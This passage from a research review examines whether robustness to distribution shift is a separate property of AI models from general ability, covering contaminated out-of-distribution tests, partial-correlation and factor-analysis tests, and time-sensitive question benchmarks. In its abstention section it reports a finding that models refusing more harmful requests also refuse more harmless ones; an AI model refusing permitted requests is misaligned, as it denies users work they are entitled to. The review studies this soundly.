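These exceptions do not refute the general pattern. On Camelyon17, the ordinary models within each network covered only a narrow range of standard accuracy, whereas the studies that found a line compared models from very weak to very strong. Standard accuracy can predict which of two very different models will do better under a shift without reliably predicting which of two similar ones will. The arXiv results are harder to reconcile with the line because both kinds of accuracy varied widely. In language, Teney and colleagues point to earlier results that also show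 an inverse pattern on three sentence-inference benchmarks, but a positive one on question-answering tests with milder shifts. All these experiments used models far smaller than current frontier models, so it is unclear how often frontier models show such trade-offs.

### Identifying out-of-distribution tests

The objection about undisclosed training data has experimental support. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separated a large collection of web images into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, then trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of the two. Models trained on only one kind generalised about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet. Ordinary CLIP's success on drawings therefore seems to depend on having drawings in its training data, in which case drawings are not out-of-distribution for it. A researcher who knew CLIP's scores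 but not its training data might have concluded that it generalises unusually well.

*OODBench* needed to know what models had trained on to check that its images were out-of-distribution. It therefore used only models whose developers disclosed their training data or made their training reproducible, and only those trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. An image counted as out-of-distribution for a category only if none of its annotations in the training data mentioned that category. Outsiders cannot repeat this check on a commercial model whose training data is private.

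Time-sensitive questions partly avoid the problem, because the date of an event can establish whether a fact is new to a model. The date can't establish whether a question is unfamiliar in other ways, such as style or subject, so the objection is still strong against claims about those, but it is much weaker against claims about missing facts.

### Two tests of a separate dimension

Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether shyness is distinct from anxiety. If out-of-distribution performance is a separate dimension, different measures of it should agree with one another, and they should add information that a model's general ability does not already provide.

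Agreement alone is not enough, because general ability can produce it. Let r_AB be the correlation between two robustness measures A and B, and let r_AG and r_BG be their correlations with general ability G. The partial correlation, which is what remains after removing the linear effect of G, is

r_AB·G = (r_AB − r_AG · r_BG) / √( (1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²) )

Suppose A and B correlate at 0.72 with each other and each correlate at 0.85 with general ability. The partial correlation is about −0.01, so general ability explains all their agreement. If each correlated at only 0.5 with general ability, the partial correlation would be 0.63, which would be good evidence that they have something else in common.

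Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to apply the agreement test. They sorted the benchmarks into four capability concepts and seven safety concepts, and set aside eight that didn't separate the models well or had formatting problems. Capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often disagreed, and some pairs for bias, refusal and unsafe content detection had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues note that such concepts may have several parts, so weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad.

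Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Two news quizzes could therefore rank models alike because both are multiple-choice, so a good test of agreement needs measures in different formats. A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what it measures. The accuracy score of BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias. The study doesn't cover robustness or change over time, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability.

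Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor accounting for 75% of the variance. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac found a general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variance, while an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues described separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

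A strong general factor makes it more likely that a new benchmark will mostly measure general ability. However, the 2026 analysis used standard tests of intelligence and practical capability, so it could not have found a robustness factor. The unexplained 25% is not evidence of such a factor either, since some of it is noise. Extracting more factors does not solve this, because the extra ones may also be noise. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which studied models that turn text into numerical representations, a ten-factor solution added dimensions that did not match those of the six-factor solution, which suggests they captured noise. The structure of the scores may also conflict with their usefulness for prediction, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found for economic benchmarks.

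Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, combined the two tests. They fine-tuned seven models from the OPT and OLMo 2 families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 32, 64 or 128 examples from one of two datasets. At intervals during training, they measured accuracy on that dataset and on seven others. For each shifted test d and stage of training t, they calculated

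e(d, t) = shifted accuracy − f(standard accuracy)

where f predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. This is the same idea as effective robustness, applied to successive stages of one model instead of to different models. If robustness were a single property, a model that did better than expected on one shifted test should also do better than expected on the others, so the values of e should correlate positively between tests.

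Scores correlated positively for some pairs of tests and negatively for others, and the sign for the same pair could change with the model. Larger models did not show a clearer pattern, although the largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, had higher raw scores than the smaller ones on most tests. After training on one dataset, that model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

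This is the most direct evidence against a single robustness dimension in language models. It shows that improvements during training do not spread reliably from one shifted test to another. However, Boglioni and colleagues fitted f separately for each model, which removes any lasting advantage of one model over another from e, so the experiment cannot show whether some models are consistently more robust than others. They also tested only one task and no model above 32 billion parameters.

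Vision research has found similar disagreement between measures. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared benchmarks for methods meant to stop models from relying on misleading cues, and found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to corruptions hardly predicts robustness to natural shifts. Together, these findings make it unlikely that robustness is a single general property. Narrower properties, such as robustness to new camera angles, could still pass both tests.

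### Applying the tests to time-sensitive questions

Time-sensitive questions can pass both tests for the wrong reason. The following example uses two invented models that are equally good on standard benchmarks. All the questions are about events and changes from autumn 2025, and the scores are percentages.

| Model | Training cutoff | News quiz, closed-book | Changed facts, closed-book | News quiz with search |
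|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | June 2025 | 35 | 20 | 92 |
| Q | December 2025 | 75 | 60 | 92 |

Q does better on both closed-book measures, even though the two models are indistinguishable in general ability. The scores therefore reflect a separate dimension, which is the training cutoff. Q's training data included the autumn's news, and nothing in the table suggests that Q generalises better. The difference disappears once both models can search.

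With a varied set of real models, an evaluator might make the opposite mistake and conclude that robustness over time is just general ability. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have later cutoffs, so scores on recent news will rise with general ability even if ability contributes little to them. Controlling for general ability would also remove part of the cutoff's effect. To separate the two effects, the evaluator needs some models of similar ability with different cutoffs, and others of different ability with similar cutoffs.

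Search is another source of agreement, because if one company's products have a better search system, they will do better on every open-book news test, regardless of how capable their models are.

Giving every model the same articles removes both influences, but it can also make the models' scores too similar for a correlation to be informative. On OKBench, all but the smallest models did about equally well once they had the article, so a correlation would mostly reflect chance. OAKS and NeoQA are more promising because they are harder, so scores can vary much more. OAKS keeps changing the facts within a story, NeoQA withholds evidence about invented events, and neither depends on knowledge of real news.

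Abstention has the strongest case for being distinct from general ability. In AbstentionBench, training two models to reason raised their accuracy but sharply lowered their abstention recall, which could not happen if both scores measured the same thing. It is less clear that abstention is a single property. Recall varied widely between datasets, which shows that some datasets are harder but not that models would rank differently on them. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This suggests that evaluators need to measure unnecessary abstention too, because otherwise they cannot distinguish awareness of ignorance from a general tendency to decline.

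None of these correlation studies applies both tests to time-sensitive questions. Ren and colleagues used adversarial language tests, Desai and colleagues did not include robustness, and Boglioni and colleagues studied only sentence inference. An adequate study would measure each candidate property (recall of new facts, replacement of old facts, abstention, and understanding of unfamiliar writing) in at least two formats. It would turn off search or give all models the same documents, and would estimate each model's effective cutoff instead of relying on the stated one. It would then compare the scores after removing the effects of general ability and of the time between cutoff and question.

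Such a study would also need nearly 90 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 after controlling for those two influences. *Safetywashing* included 26 chat models, and Desai and colleagues tested 53 models. The true requirement would probably be higher than 90, because models from the same developer often share training data and methods and so provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models.
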